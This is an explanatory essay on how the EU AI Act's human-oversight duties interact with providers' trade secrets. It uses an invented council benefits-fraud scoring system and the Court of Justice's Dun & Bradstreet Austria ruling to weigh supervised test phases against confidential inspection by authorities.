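# Human oversight of AI systems whose algorithms are trade secrets, and supervised test phases as a way to reconcile the two

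## Overseers, providers and the knowledge that divides them

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system in use and corrects, overrides or stops it when it goes wrong. Lawmakers increasingly require oversight where a bad output can hurt someone, as in medicine, hiring, policing and welfare payments. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires it for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk.

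Many of these systems come from companies that treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Information is a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An overseer has to know enough about a system to notice when it fails, but the company may lawfully withhold much of the information about it. One proposed solution is a test phase, in which future overseers try the system in their own workplace and learn how it behaves without seeing how it works.

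### Four roles and an ambiguous word

Suppose a town's benefits office buys software to detect fraud. The software gives each application for housing support a risk score from 0 to 100 and flags the highest scores for a fraud check, which delays payment by some weeks. The developer will not disclose how the software calculates the scores. A caseworker oversees the software. She can clear a flag, order a check that the software did not suggest, or ask her managers to switch it off.

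The office is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. According to Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, one in three local councils at one time used risk-scoring software on claims for housing benefit and council tax support. The councils bought it from private firms, including the credit reference agency TransUnion, and a secret model compared each application with earlier fraudulent ones.

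Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The benefits office is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) followed both terms through the drafts of the Act and thought the division sensible, since the provider controls the design and the deployer controls the staffing. But they also noted that if the provider chooses the wrong oversight tools or builds them badly, the deployer can oversee the system only as well as those tools allow.

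The caseworker is the overseer. Overseers tend to be either experts in the subject matter or people trained specially to spot AI failures, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes, and she is an expert in benefits, not software. An overseer need not be the person who operates the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person may fill together, and the caseworker fills both because she also decides the claims. The two roles can conflict if the office rewards her for speed. The remaining role is the authority, a public body that enforces the rules on AI systems and is seldom present when a system makes a mistake.

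"Supervisor" would be the natural word for the caseworker's job, but it can also mean a regulator. Griesel and Matschak write "human supervisor" for the caseworker's role, while *Transparency of facial recognition technology and trade secrets* uses "supervisory authorities" for the public bodies that investigate and punish breaches. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is itself the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, yet its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) applies "human supervisors" to frontline advisers in Polish job centres. "Overseer" refers to only one role, though Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, avoid it because it recalls the plantation in the United States, and write "oversight person" instead.

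### Four levels of knowledge

The caseworker might have any of four levels of knowledge about the software: its capacities and limits, how to read an output, the logic that produced the output, and the internals. The internals are the code, the training data and the parameters, which are the numbers that training has set.

The software's capacities and limits are what it does well, where it fails and how often. The caseworker would want to know what share of fraudulent claims it misses, what share of honest ones it flags, and which claimants it misjudges most often, perhaps people with irregular earnings or people who have just moved. In the training the EDPS recommends for overseers, capabilities and limitations come first, along with a general idea of how the system works and a sample of cases in which it failed.

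An output can be hard to interpret. A score of 85 could mean an 85 percent chance of fraud, or only that the application scored higher than 85 percent of the others. Suppose the score is a ranking of this kind, and that out of a hundred applications, two are fraudulent and the software flags the top twenty. At least eighteen of the flagged households are then honest, but a caseworker who reads the scores as probabilities will think each of them probably committed fraud. She therefore needs to know what the score measures, where the threshold for a flag lies and who set it.

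The logic behind an output is the reason the system gave a particular application its score. Specialists distinguish local explanations, which connect one input with one output, from global explanations, which describe how a model decides in general. The caseworker mostly wants local ones. If she knows that a recent change of address pushed the score up, she can ring the landlord; otherwise she has to go through the whole file and guess. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) recounts that civil servants had to review by hand each person whom the system marked as a fraud risk, and got no information about why the score was high. By contrast, GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, has published a chart of the estimated weight of each input in "Really Single", a Danish benefit-fraud model. Inputs about housing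 and residency appear to weigh heavily. The chart is only a global explanation, but a caseworker could already use it to see where to look.

Access to the internals, often called white-box access, is rare outside the company. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, approached dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed. After months of negotiation, the reporters obtained the model, source code and training data of the city's welfare risk-scoring system. The caseworker could do little with source code. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system, and a program that an engineer can follow may be unintelligible to her. The training data could be more useful to her. If past fraud checks concentrated on a few neighbourhoods, the software may have learned whom the office used to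 investigate rather than who cheated, and a caseworker with some years in the job might recognise the pattern at once.

### What providers keep back, and why

Providers guard the internals of their systems most closely. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era*, a legal commentary, lists model weights, architectures, internal algorithms, data pipelines and training protocols among the assets best suited to trade secrecy, which begins at once and lasts as long as the secret does. The list also includes "evaluation frameworks", the methods by which a company tests its own product. Keeping these methods secret also restricts what overseers can know about a system's capacities and limits, because an error rate means little to someone who cannot learn how the provider measured it.

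Access to the logic behind outputs is disputed. A provider may be willing to disclose some of the reasons but not all of them, since a competitor who collected the reasons for thousands of outputs could build a fair imitation. Providers have less to lose from disclosure at the remaining two levels, because customers need a manual and software that nobody can understand is hard to sell.

Providers' reasons for secrecy are mostly commercial. Corporate Compliance Insights' *How to keep trade secrets secret* cites reverse-engineering and the loss of competitive advantage. It adds that a regulator holding a company's source code may leak it through a security breach or human error. In fraud detection, secrecy is also meant to stop people from gaming the system, a reason the deployer often shares. Claimants who knew that a change of address raises their score could delay reporting one.

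None of this is aimed at the caseworker, who is neither a competitor nor a claimant. The case for withholding the information from her is that it might get out later, when she moves to another employer or when her notes end up in an appeal file. A confidentiality agreement might address some of that worry. EU law already takes this approach with authorities. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a scheme in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under a duty of confidence. It is a little odd that an official who may never see the software running can have more right to examine how it works than the person who uses it every day.

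Complexity, as well as secrecy, can make a system opaque. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes concealment, a policy choice that ordinary legal reform can undo, from complexity, which can overwhelm reviewers even when they can understand each part of the system. Some machine-learning systems are opaque even to their developers. If a provider published everything, the caseworker might therefore still not know why one family got a score of 85. What she does learn can also go out of date. *Update Opacity* (2026) uses that term for cases where a system changes and its users cannot tell why its outputs have changed.

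### The strong and the weak form of the conflict

The strongest view of the conflict between oversight and secrecy is that it cannot be resolved. On this view, people cannot oversee a system without understanding it, and understanding it means knowing how it reaches its outputs, so a provider that hides the logic makes oversight impossible. Griesel and Matschak come close to this position when they call information about the AI's reasoning "an important prerequisite" for a person who has to judge outputs and correct errors. The Dutch reviews show its appeal, since a score given without reasons is hard to challenge.

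But the strong form of the claim would rule out human oversight of deep neural networks even when their source code is open. Griesel and Matschak concede that the reasoning of these networks is too complex for a human user to reconstruct in every unusual case. If oversight required such reconstruction, trade secrecy would make no difference. Griesel and Matschak also warn of "ersatz understanding", in which an explanation gives people a feeling of insight that does not match what the model does.

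The weak form asks for less. For Sterz and colleagues the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: she can change the system's behaviour or its effects. When the caseworker clears a flag, the payment has to go out.
- Epistemic access: she has "sufficient knowledge" of the situation in which she decides, including the risks, the means of intervening and what each would lead to.
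- Self-control: she is able to pay attention, choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job can prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and is not merely trying to clear the pile by Friday.

Trade secrecy mainly affects epistemic access, for which Sterz and colleagues require much less than full understanding. An overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects of the situation, provided she knows enough to achieve her aims. They read the AI Act as requiring her to understand the system's limitations, "though not necessarily all details of the system". They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, a caseworker whose employer and supplier have left her without the necessary knowledge is not responsible for the failures she misses, even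 if her job description says she is.

The weak form is the more plausible of the two, but it doesn't settle how much knowledge is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep the term vague because the answer varies with the setting. In the benefits office, it also varies with the kind of fault. A caseworker can catch a wrong flag on a single household by checking the file and telephoning the applicant, without knowing anything about the algorithm. Discrimination is harder to detect. The Dutch system flagged non-Dutch nationals more often, which no single file would have revealed. Someone who counted flags by nationality could have found the pattern without access to the code, but the count alone would not have shown which input to remove. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, as distinct from correcting single outputs in real time, and they expect it to need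 information that the person at the desk may not have. Fraudulent claims that the software misses are even harder for the caseworker to detect, because she spends her day on the claims it flags.

### Automation bias

Overseers can have sufficient knowledge and still fail to use it. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Disclosure by the provider helps mainly with availability. Noticing and interpreting the information depend heavily on the overseer's attention and judgment, and the best-known hazard there is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

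Psychologists described automation bias in aviation long before today's AI. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a caseworker passes an obviously forged payslip because the application had a low score. In a commission error, they follow the machine when it is wrong, as when she opens an investigation into a blameless family because the score was 90.

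A good track record makes automation bias worse. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to something else, and Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for what follows when nothing bad happens for a while. Ignorance of the system can also contribute. The EDPS observes that operators who feel unqualified to challenge a specialised system tend to defer to its apparent expertise. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that technical, psychological, social and normative factors all contribute and interact. Even a caseworker who fully understood the algorithm might therefore accept its flags without checking them when busy.

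### The test phase in outline

A test phase is a limited, supervised period in which a system runs in its real operating environment before anyone relies on its outputs. In the benefits office, it might last three months. The software would score each new application, and the caseworker would decide the claim by the old method without seeing the score. Afterwards, she would compare the scores with her decisions and look into the disagreements. A trial like this, which runs live cases through the system but hides its outputs from the people making decisions, is called a silent trial. The caseworker needs only black-box access, meaning that she can enter applications and see the resulting scores, while the provider keeps its code, parameters and training data to itself.

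## What the law lets the overseer know and the provider withhold

If the town were in the EU, the benefits software would almost certainly count as high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The software doesn't fit this description perfectly, because it scores fraud risk and leaves eligibility to the caseworker. But a flag holds up the payment, and Annex III's exemption for detecting financial fraud applies only to credit scoring. Having a person make every decision would not exempt the software either, because human involvement is irrelevant to the classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines, according to Data Protection Report's legal commentary *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

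The duties for systems in Annex III were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence* by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The EU's changes to the Act in July 2026 weakened a general duty to train staff but did not change the provisions on oversight and instructions for use. The firm's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), incorporates these changes.

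### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight, and it binds the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must supply it in a form that enables overseers to do five things:

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected performance. The caseworker should know that the software does badly on irregular earnings, say, and notice if the number of flags doubles in a week.
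- (b) Stay aware of automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, which for her includes knowing whether a score of 85 is a probability or a ranking.
- (d) Decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

None of the five points mentions the algorithm. Point (c) comes closest with its reference to the "interpretation tools and methods available", but a provider that has built no such tools could reply that none are available. Griesel and Matschak doubt that an explanation only a machine can read would be enough. They also find it unclear whether the tools must be up to date, and suspect that the wording covers even outdated ones if they still lead to correct interpretations.

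All five abilities are subject to the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". In In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, Krzysztof Wojdyło, a Polish lawyer, warns against using "appropriate" as an excuse to drop a measure. He also infers from point (d) that reviewing a selection of cases afterwards may be enough if a person can undo the output, but that otherwise the overseer has to see each case before the output takes effect. The benefits office can clear a flag at any time, but a family that has gone six weeks without help with the rent may already have lost its flat. Wojdyło's reasoning therefore supports showing the caseworker every flag before it delays a payment.

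The Act gives the overseer no right of her own to this information. The provider owes it to the deployer, and she depends on the deployer, her employer, to pass it on.

### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's 2021 proposal was more demanding than the final Act, requiring overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, described it as the first general and sharply worded oversight requirement for AI in European law. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring only a "sufficient" understanding of what is relevant. The final Act requires overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", which Griesel and Matschak regard as closer to Parliament's position and as an appropriate compromise. Citing Enqvist, they explain that the wording changed because complete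 understanding of a partly autonomous system is hardly feasible, if feasible at all.

That reason concerns complexity, but the change also helped providers with trade secrets. The 2021 wording referred to a system's capacities and limitations, not its code, but nobody can fully know those limitations from the outside. Some failures occur only with rare combinations of inputs, and the provider's design documents are often the best guide to finding them. If "fully" had stayed in the text, a deployer could have argued that a provider who withheld those documents was making compliance impossible. Under the final wording, the provider can answer that the overseer already has everything relevant.

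The Act does not settle who decides what is relevant, so the provider decides first, because it writes the instructions. The provider may regard poor performance on people who have just moved as a minor weakness, while an office near a university sees claims from such people every day.

"Properly" is also vague, but the same clause requires overseers to be able to monitor the system and detect when it malfunctions, so it makes sense to call an understanding proper if it lets them do that. An authority could test this by giving the caseworker a batch of scores, some of them wrong, and counting how many errors she catches. It could also just check that she has received a manual and attended a course. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes this choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests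 that take a lot of resources. The wording of Article 14 supports empirical testing, although limited budgets will push authorities towards checklists.

Testing cannot replace oversight. The expert group that advised the Commission before the Act considered letting intensive testing make up for weaker human supervision. But Griesel and Matschak point out that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are cumulative, so a provider has to meet all of them. Griesel and Matschak leave open whether a system that exceeds the other requirements could have somewhat less oversight, but they expect little leeway. Even with a test phase, the provider must therefore build a system that people can oversee, and the office, as the deployer, must assign an overseer under Article 26.

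### The manual and the technical file

The provider must write instructions for use and technical documentation. The instructions go to the deployer with the system and, under Article 13, must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The technical documentation, required by Article 11, contains the information listed in Annex IV, and the provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years. Authorities that obtain it must treat it as confidential under Article 78. The table compares the two, following the text in Osborne Clarke.

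| Subject | Instructions for use (deployer) | Technical documentation (authorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Expected level, the metrics, and known circumstances that affect it | Also the test procedures, signed test reports and an account of why the metrics suit the system |
| Accuracy for particular groups | When appropriate | Accuracy for the groups on whom the system is meant for use, and measures of possible discrimination |
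| Risks | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk and the risk management system |
| Meaning of outputs | Where applicable, information for interpreting them | The provider's assessment of the technical aids that interpretation requires |
| Logic | Where applicable, the system's own capacity to help explain its outputs | General logic of the algorithms, main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, trade-offs |
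| Data | When appropriate, input specifications or other relevant information about the data sets | Where relevant, the data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning |
| Changes | Those the provider planned in advance | Those in detail, and other relevant changes over the system's life |
| Oversight | The oversight measures, including aids to interpretation | The provider's assessment of which measures the system needs |
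| Source code and parameter values | Not listed | Not listed |

The technical file can contain less than the table suggests. A provider must include the items in Annex IV only as far as they apply to its system, and small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. A firm that sells fraud software to town councils could easily be small enough to qualify.

The widest gap concerns the software's logic. An authority can find out what the provider designed the software to optimise and which trade-offs it accepted, but Article 13 does not require anyone to tell the caseworker. If she knew that the provider had set out to catch as many frauds as possible, and so will have tolerated many false flags, she would know to treat a flag as a weak hint.

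The instructions must state the software's accuracy, with no "where applicable" or "when appropriate" to weaken the duty, but a single figure can mislead. Suppose again that two of the office's hundred applications are fraudulent, and that the software flags twenty, including both frauds. It has classified 82 correctly: the two frauds and the eighty honest applications it left alone. Software that never flagged anyone would get 98 right. A manual that reported only this kind of accuracy would make useless software look better than useful software. The provider has to tell the office which metric it used, but has to explain why the metric is suitable only in the technical file.

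The qualified items matter at least as much. The provider has to include performance by group only "when appropriate". This would have been the most important number in the Dutch childcare benefit system, which flagged non-Dutch nationals more often. Leaving it out seems hard to justify for software that scores people claiming housing support, but the provider decides first whether to include it, and the caseworker may never learn about that decision.

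Article 13 has no exception for trade secrets, but Article 25, which covers companies that take over or alter someone else's system, does. Lawyers could argue from this contrast that the EU deliberately left secrets unprotected in the instructions for use. A provider would reply that Article 13 requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", which leaves room for secrecy. The first argument is stronger for overall accuracy and known risks, which the provider must always disclose, while the provider's reply is stronger for the qualified items.

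Article 25 also shows how much more disclosure the EU could have required. An organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. The original provider must then tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical documentation and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", subject to the protection of trade secrets. A benefits office could in theory rebrand its software to obtain all this, but it would also take on every duty of a provider, which few towns would want.

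### The employer's part

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not define "necessary". Griesel and Matschak add that the Act does not specify how many qualified people a deployer needs or whether the deployer may outsource oversight.

No provision explicitly requires a deployer to oversee the system. Wojdyło calls this an essential defect but thinks the duty exists anyway, because deployers must follow the instructions for use and the instructions must describe the oversight measures. His reading is sensible, and it makes the instructions even more important. Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor.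 A caseworker can hardly report a limitation that the instructions omit unless she has discovered it herself.

The office is also responsible for most of her training, although it knows less about the software than the provider does. Parliament wanted providers to make overseers specifically aware of automation bias. Griesel and Matschak recount that the negotiators moved this idea into a general duty of "AI literacy", which providers owe only to their own staff and others who work with AI systems on their behalf. When providers choose oversight measures, they must consider how much knowledge they can expect of the deployer, but Griesel and Matschak think this requirement is easy to satisfy because providers need not investigate.

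The literacy duty also binds deployers, but the July 2026 amendments relaxed it. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who use AI were sufficiently literate in it. They must now support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26's competence requirement did not change, so the caseworker must still be competent, whatever her colleagues' level of AI literacy.

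Competence in this sense need not include knowledge of the algorithm. *The Deployment of an AI System*, a chapter in a data protection training course, discusses literacy under the older wording. It says that developers who maintain a system need some detail about how it works, while operators need to know its role, safety margins, known risks and correct use. A provider could teach operators all of this without revealing a trade secret.

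### What counts as a secret, and who may find it out

Directive 2016/943 sets the three conditions for a trade secret in EU law, which are secrecy, commercial value and reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Secrecy need not be absolute; according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the information only has to be not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information.

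The scoring formula in the benefits software probably meets all three. It would still meet them if the provider explained it to the caseworker under a confidentiality agreement, because telling one person bound to secrecy does not make the formula generally known. The Directive therefore does not forbid the provider to tell her. The Directive also treats disclosure as lawful where EU law requires it, as Article 13 does for the level of accuracy. The provider can decline to share anything the law does not require it to disclose.

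A trade secret also gives weaker protection than a patent, because other people may work it out for themselves. Article 3 lists the lawful ways of acquiring one, including independent discovery and "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product (IPPT, *Article 3*). The product must be publicly available or lawfully in the possession of the person studying it, and that person must have no valid legal duty to limit what they acquire. Such a duty usually comes from a contract.

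Suppose the caseworker enters the same invented application fifty times, changing only the date of the last move, and sees the score rise as the date gets more recent. She has learned part of the formula, and Article 3 allows this unless the office's licence prohibits it. This is less certain if the software runs on the provider's servers, because the office then uses the product without obviously possessing it, and software sold only to councils may not count as available to the public. Article 3 also allows any other practice in line with honest commercial practices, which might cover this case.

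Much of what an overseer wants to learn needs no such permission. If the software flagged 300 claims last quarter and 270 of them turned out to be honest, those figures are facts about the office's own work. It is difficult to see how they could be the provider's secret, although a contract might still restrict what the office can publish. The rule on testing matters when the office tries to reconstruct how the software scores people. Providers also have most reason to prohibit this in the licence. If caseworkers in forty towns all found out that a recent move raises the score, that information might become too widely known in the trade to remain secret.

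Another route, under Article 3, is the right of workers and their representatives to information and consultation under EU and national law. The caseworker's staff council could use this right to ask how the software works, but it would be asking her employer, which does not have the formula either.

### What reaches the caseworker's desk

Suppose the software gives a score of 85 to a mother of two who moved in March. If the provider and the office both follow the law, the caseworker knows what the software is for, how accurate the provider expects it to be, and which circumstances are known to make it less accurate. She should know that 85 is a ranking, since she could not otherwise interpret the output as Article 14 requires. She knows how to clear the flag and has the authority to do so. The instructions should explain how to collect and read the system's logs, which the office must keep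 for at least six months if it controls them. She or a colleague may be able to combine the logs with the office's case files to count flags by nationality or neighbourhood.

The caseworker probably doesn't know that the move pushed the score up. The provider has to describe the software's capacity to explain its outputs "where applicable", so it has little to describe if it built in no such capacity. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much an explanation would help her. She will not see the test reports or the provider's reasons for its design choices, and will get at most a summary of the training data. The authority may be able to find out from the technical file whether the software learned from checks concentrated on a few neighbourhoods, but she has no right to see that file.

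Across the four levels of knowledge, the law gives the overseer a fair amount about the system's capacities and limits and about how to read an output, little about the logic behind the output, and nothing she can count on about the internals. The accuracy figures come from the provider's tests, which need not have included any claims from her town.

### Guidelines and draft standards

Official guidance has so far provided few details. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help organisations decide whether a system is high-risk, but do not cover what providers must then tell deployers. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, noted in May that guidance on the compliance duties was still to follow, and that the classification guidelines had missed their 2 February deadline.

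Technical standards may prove more useful. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that its system meets the matching requirements of the Act. Providers can choose another method, but Griesel and Matschak expect most to follow the standards because doing so spares them from interpreting the law on their own. A draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. Its table of contents, which appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, lists clauses on helping overseers interpret outputs, on their training material and on testing for automation bias. The first two clauses together take up about a page.

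The draft does not go into much detail about particular uses, and could not in a page. Its scope, as listed in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector, and its main audience is organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It can call for providers to prepare training material, but a list of what a housing benefit caseworker must know about a fraud score would have to come from elsewhere. ISO/IEC's international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is broader still because it applies to all types of organisation.

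## Confidential inspection by authorities, courts and outside experts

The main alternative to a test phase is to have an official, a judge or an outside expert inspect the system on the overseer's behalf. The inspector promises to keep the provider's secrets and acts on the findings, while the overseer, such as a caseworker, never sees the scoring formula. The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale named this idea "qualified transparency", and *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) argues that the AI Act puts it into practice.

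An inspector with access to the training data could establish directly whether past fraud checks had skewed the software, while the caseworker could only suspect it from the pattern of flags, probably after months. Providers also risk less by showing a formula to one official bound to secrecy than by explaining it to staff in forty town halls.

### What inspectors may see

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, have the widest access. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 74*, requires providers to give them "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the authorities need these for their tasks. According to Söderlund, general EU rules on product safety also allow authorities to demand technical information about a product and inspect a company's premises unannounced.

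Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also first have exhausted the tests, audits and checks possible with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. These conditions apply even though the officials are bound to secrecy. An authority investigating the benefits software would probably begin much as the caseworker might, by entering applications and comparing the scores, though it would also have the training data.

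An authority that obtains the source code might learn little from it. In a system that learns from data, the program can be quite ordinary, and most of what the system has learned is in the parameters. Article 74 does not mention parameters, but Annex VII does in its rules for notified bodies, which are organisations, typically private certification firms, that check products before they go on sale. Söderlund points out that notified bodies may examine the relevant parameters but not the source code, although the Commission's 2021 proposal would have given them both. Söderlund thinks this changed probably because providers doubted that notified bodies would keep the code safe. A notified body can also ask the provider for more tests, and run its own if the results do not satisfy it.

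However, a notified body is unlikely to examine the benefits software. The Act requires one for products such as medical devices, which already need an outside assessment under other EU laws, while providers of systems listed in Annex III can mostly assess their own systems. Söderlund questions this difference, since software that decides about social benefits or supports the police may be as risky as some medical software. Söderlund also notes that the Commission can extend outside assessment later.

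For now, an outsider will look inside the benefits software only if an authority decides to investigate, perhaps after a complaint. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen, can also obtain the documentation when their work requires it. If the documents do not show whether the system has infringed someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests.

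### The dispute over Article 78

Article 78 obliges everyone involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets they learn, including source code. Söderlund considers it sensible to pair this duty with the authorities' right of access. The provider must hand over whatever an authority needs to assess compliance, even if it is a trade secret, and the authority must keep it confidential. EU trade secrets law already allows disclosure to public authorities on these terms. For this arrangement to work, inspectors also need expertise, independence and the power to impose penalties, and the Act provides for all of these, at least on paper.

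Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, takes nearly the opposite view in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, arguing that Article 78 favours secrecy. Authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, while a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. Authorities may therefore have to fight for access before they can investigate, and the Act contains no procedure for settling the dispute. Gauci would reverse the burden, giving the company 30 days to show what specific harm disclosure would cause. If it failed, the authority would automatically receive the material in a secure environment, where experts could examine it.

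This criticism goes too far as a reading of the text. Article 74 gives authorities the right to see the material, and Article 78 mainly governs what they do with it afterwards. Margoni and King also read Article 78 as a limit on what authorities pass on, which leaves the provider's duty to disclose intact. But Gauci has a point about procedure, because Article 74 limits access to what is necessary, and a reluctant provider could spend months arguing about what that includes. A 30-day deadline would make this tactic much less useful and would put little burden on a provider with a genuine secret.

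In *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, Spina Alì and Yu (2021) regretted that the draft Act would let only public authorities see the documentation, because independent researchers had uncovered several of the best-known failures of AI. Researchers had found, for instance, that self-driving cars were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, and that an algorithm for predicting reoffending discriminated against Black people.

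They proposed a system of access on demand, modelled on the European Medicines Agency's rules for publishing clinical data. Under those rules, anyone who creates a username and password can read documents on screen, and people who prove their identity can download them. For AI, Spina Alì and Yu would add several protections:

- The agency would withhold purely commercial information, and providers could object to the release of particular passages.
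- Reviewers would get random samples of a data set where these were enough to run their checks.
- Users would have to accept confidentiality terms, possibly backed by a deposit or penalties.
- Publication could wait for a fixed period, such as a year, to give the provider a head start.

This proposal would do the most for the caseworker, because she could register like anyone else. But the comparison with medicines is imperfect. As Spina Alì and Yu mention, most countries give a drug company a period in which competitors cannot rely on its trial data to get their own products approved. A software company has no equivalent protection for its scoring formula, and once enough people had read it, it would be hard to call it secret. The scheme seems better suited to test reports and samples of training data. These are more useful to a caseworker than the formula, but the final Act kept them confidential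 too.

### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a similar conflict over credit scores. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and lost in 2019. It still gave CK no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, ruled that she had already received enough.

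The agency had given CK incomplete information, which also indicated that she had very good credit even though the actual profiling had led to the refusal. CK then asked a Vienna court to enforce the earlier decision, and the court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

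The list of scores is the most interesting item for a test phase. With enough anonymised detail about the people behind the scores, CK could have checked the agency's explanation against its results, much as a tester with black-box access compares inputs with outputs. She had already noticed that something was wrong without seeing the formula, because the explanation didn't fit the outcome, but she could not tell from this mismatch where the error was.

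The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025. It held that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judgment weighs against the view that people can understand a system only if they see its algorithm.

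A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the competent authority or court, "which must balance the rights and interests at issue", according to the judgment as quoted by the German blog datenschutz notizen. The authority or court then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot settle the matter in advance. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that the GDPR rules out provisions like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

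The law firm A&O Shearman expects the judgment to lead to further questions about when and how companies should consult an authority, and to more work for the authorities. An agency that produces millions of scores could generate many disputes.

### From credit scores to the AI Act

Margoni and King derive from the case a general principle they call "authority-mediated trade secrecy". A provider that wants to withhold information has to prove that the information is a trade secret and that secrecy is necessary. An independent authority decides and gives reasons that a court can review. Even if the provider wins, it has to supply an intelligible summary.

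They find a similar approach in EU law on public contracts. In *Antea Polska*, a 2022 case, the Court held that a public body awarding a contract may not automatically accept a bidder's claim that information is secret. It must ask for proof and, as far as possible, disclose the essential content in neutral form. The benefits office would be such a body when it bought the software. The rule mostly helps competing bidders, but an office that has made a provider justify its secrecy is in a better position to ask what its own staff may be told.

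Margoni and King apply the principle to the rules on general-purpose AI models, especially the public summary of their training data. They argue that transparency deserves the same protection there because it too helps people exercise their fundamental rights. This argument is reasonable for claimants but weaker for overseers. The caseworker wants to know the logic so that she can do her job properly, but she has no individual right to know it for an authority to weigh against the provider's secret.

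The claimant's right also has limits. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) discusses the GDPR's narrow focus on decisions based solely on automated processing, which even nominal human involvement might avoid. EU data protection authorities have responded that the involvement must be meaningful. If the caseworker seriously examines every flag, the families she deals with may fall outside the protection that CK relied on. If she approves the flags without looking, they have a good argument that the software made the decision. The office would then probably have to get the necessary information from the provider and give the families an explanation, so the caseworker might learn why the software flagged a family only because she had failed to question the flag.

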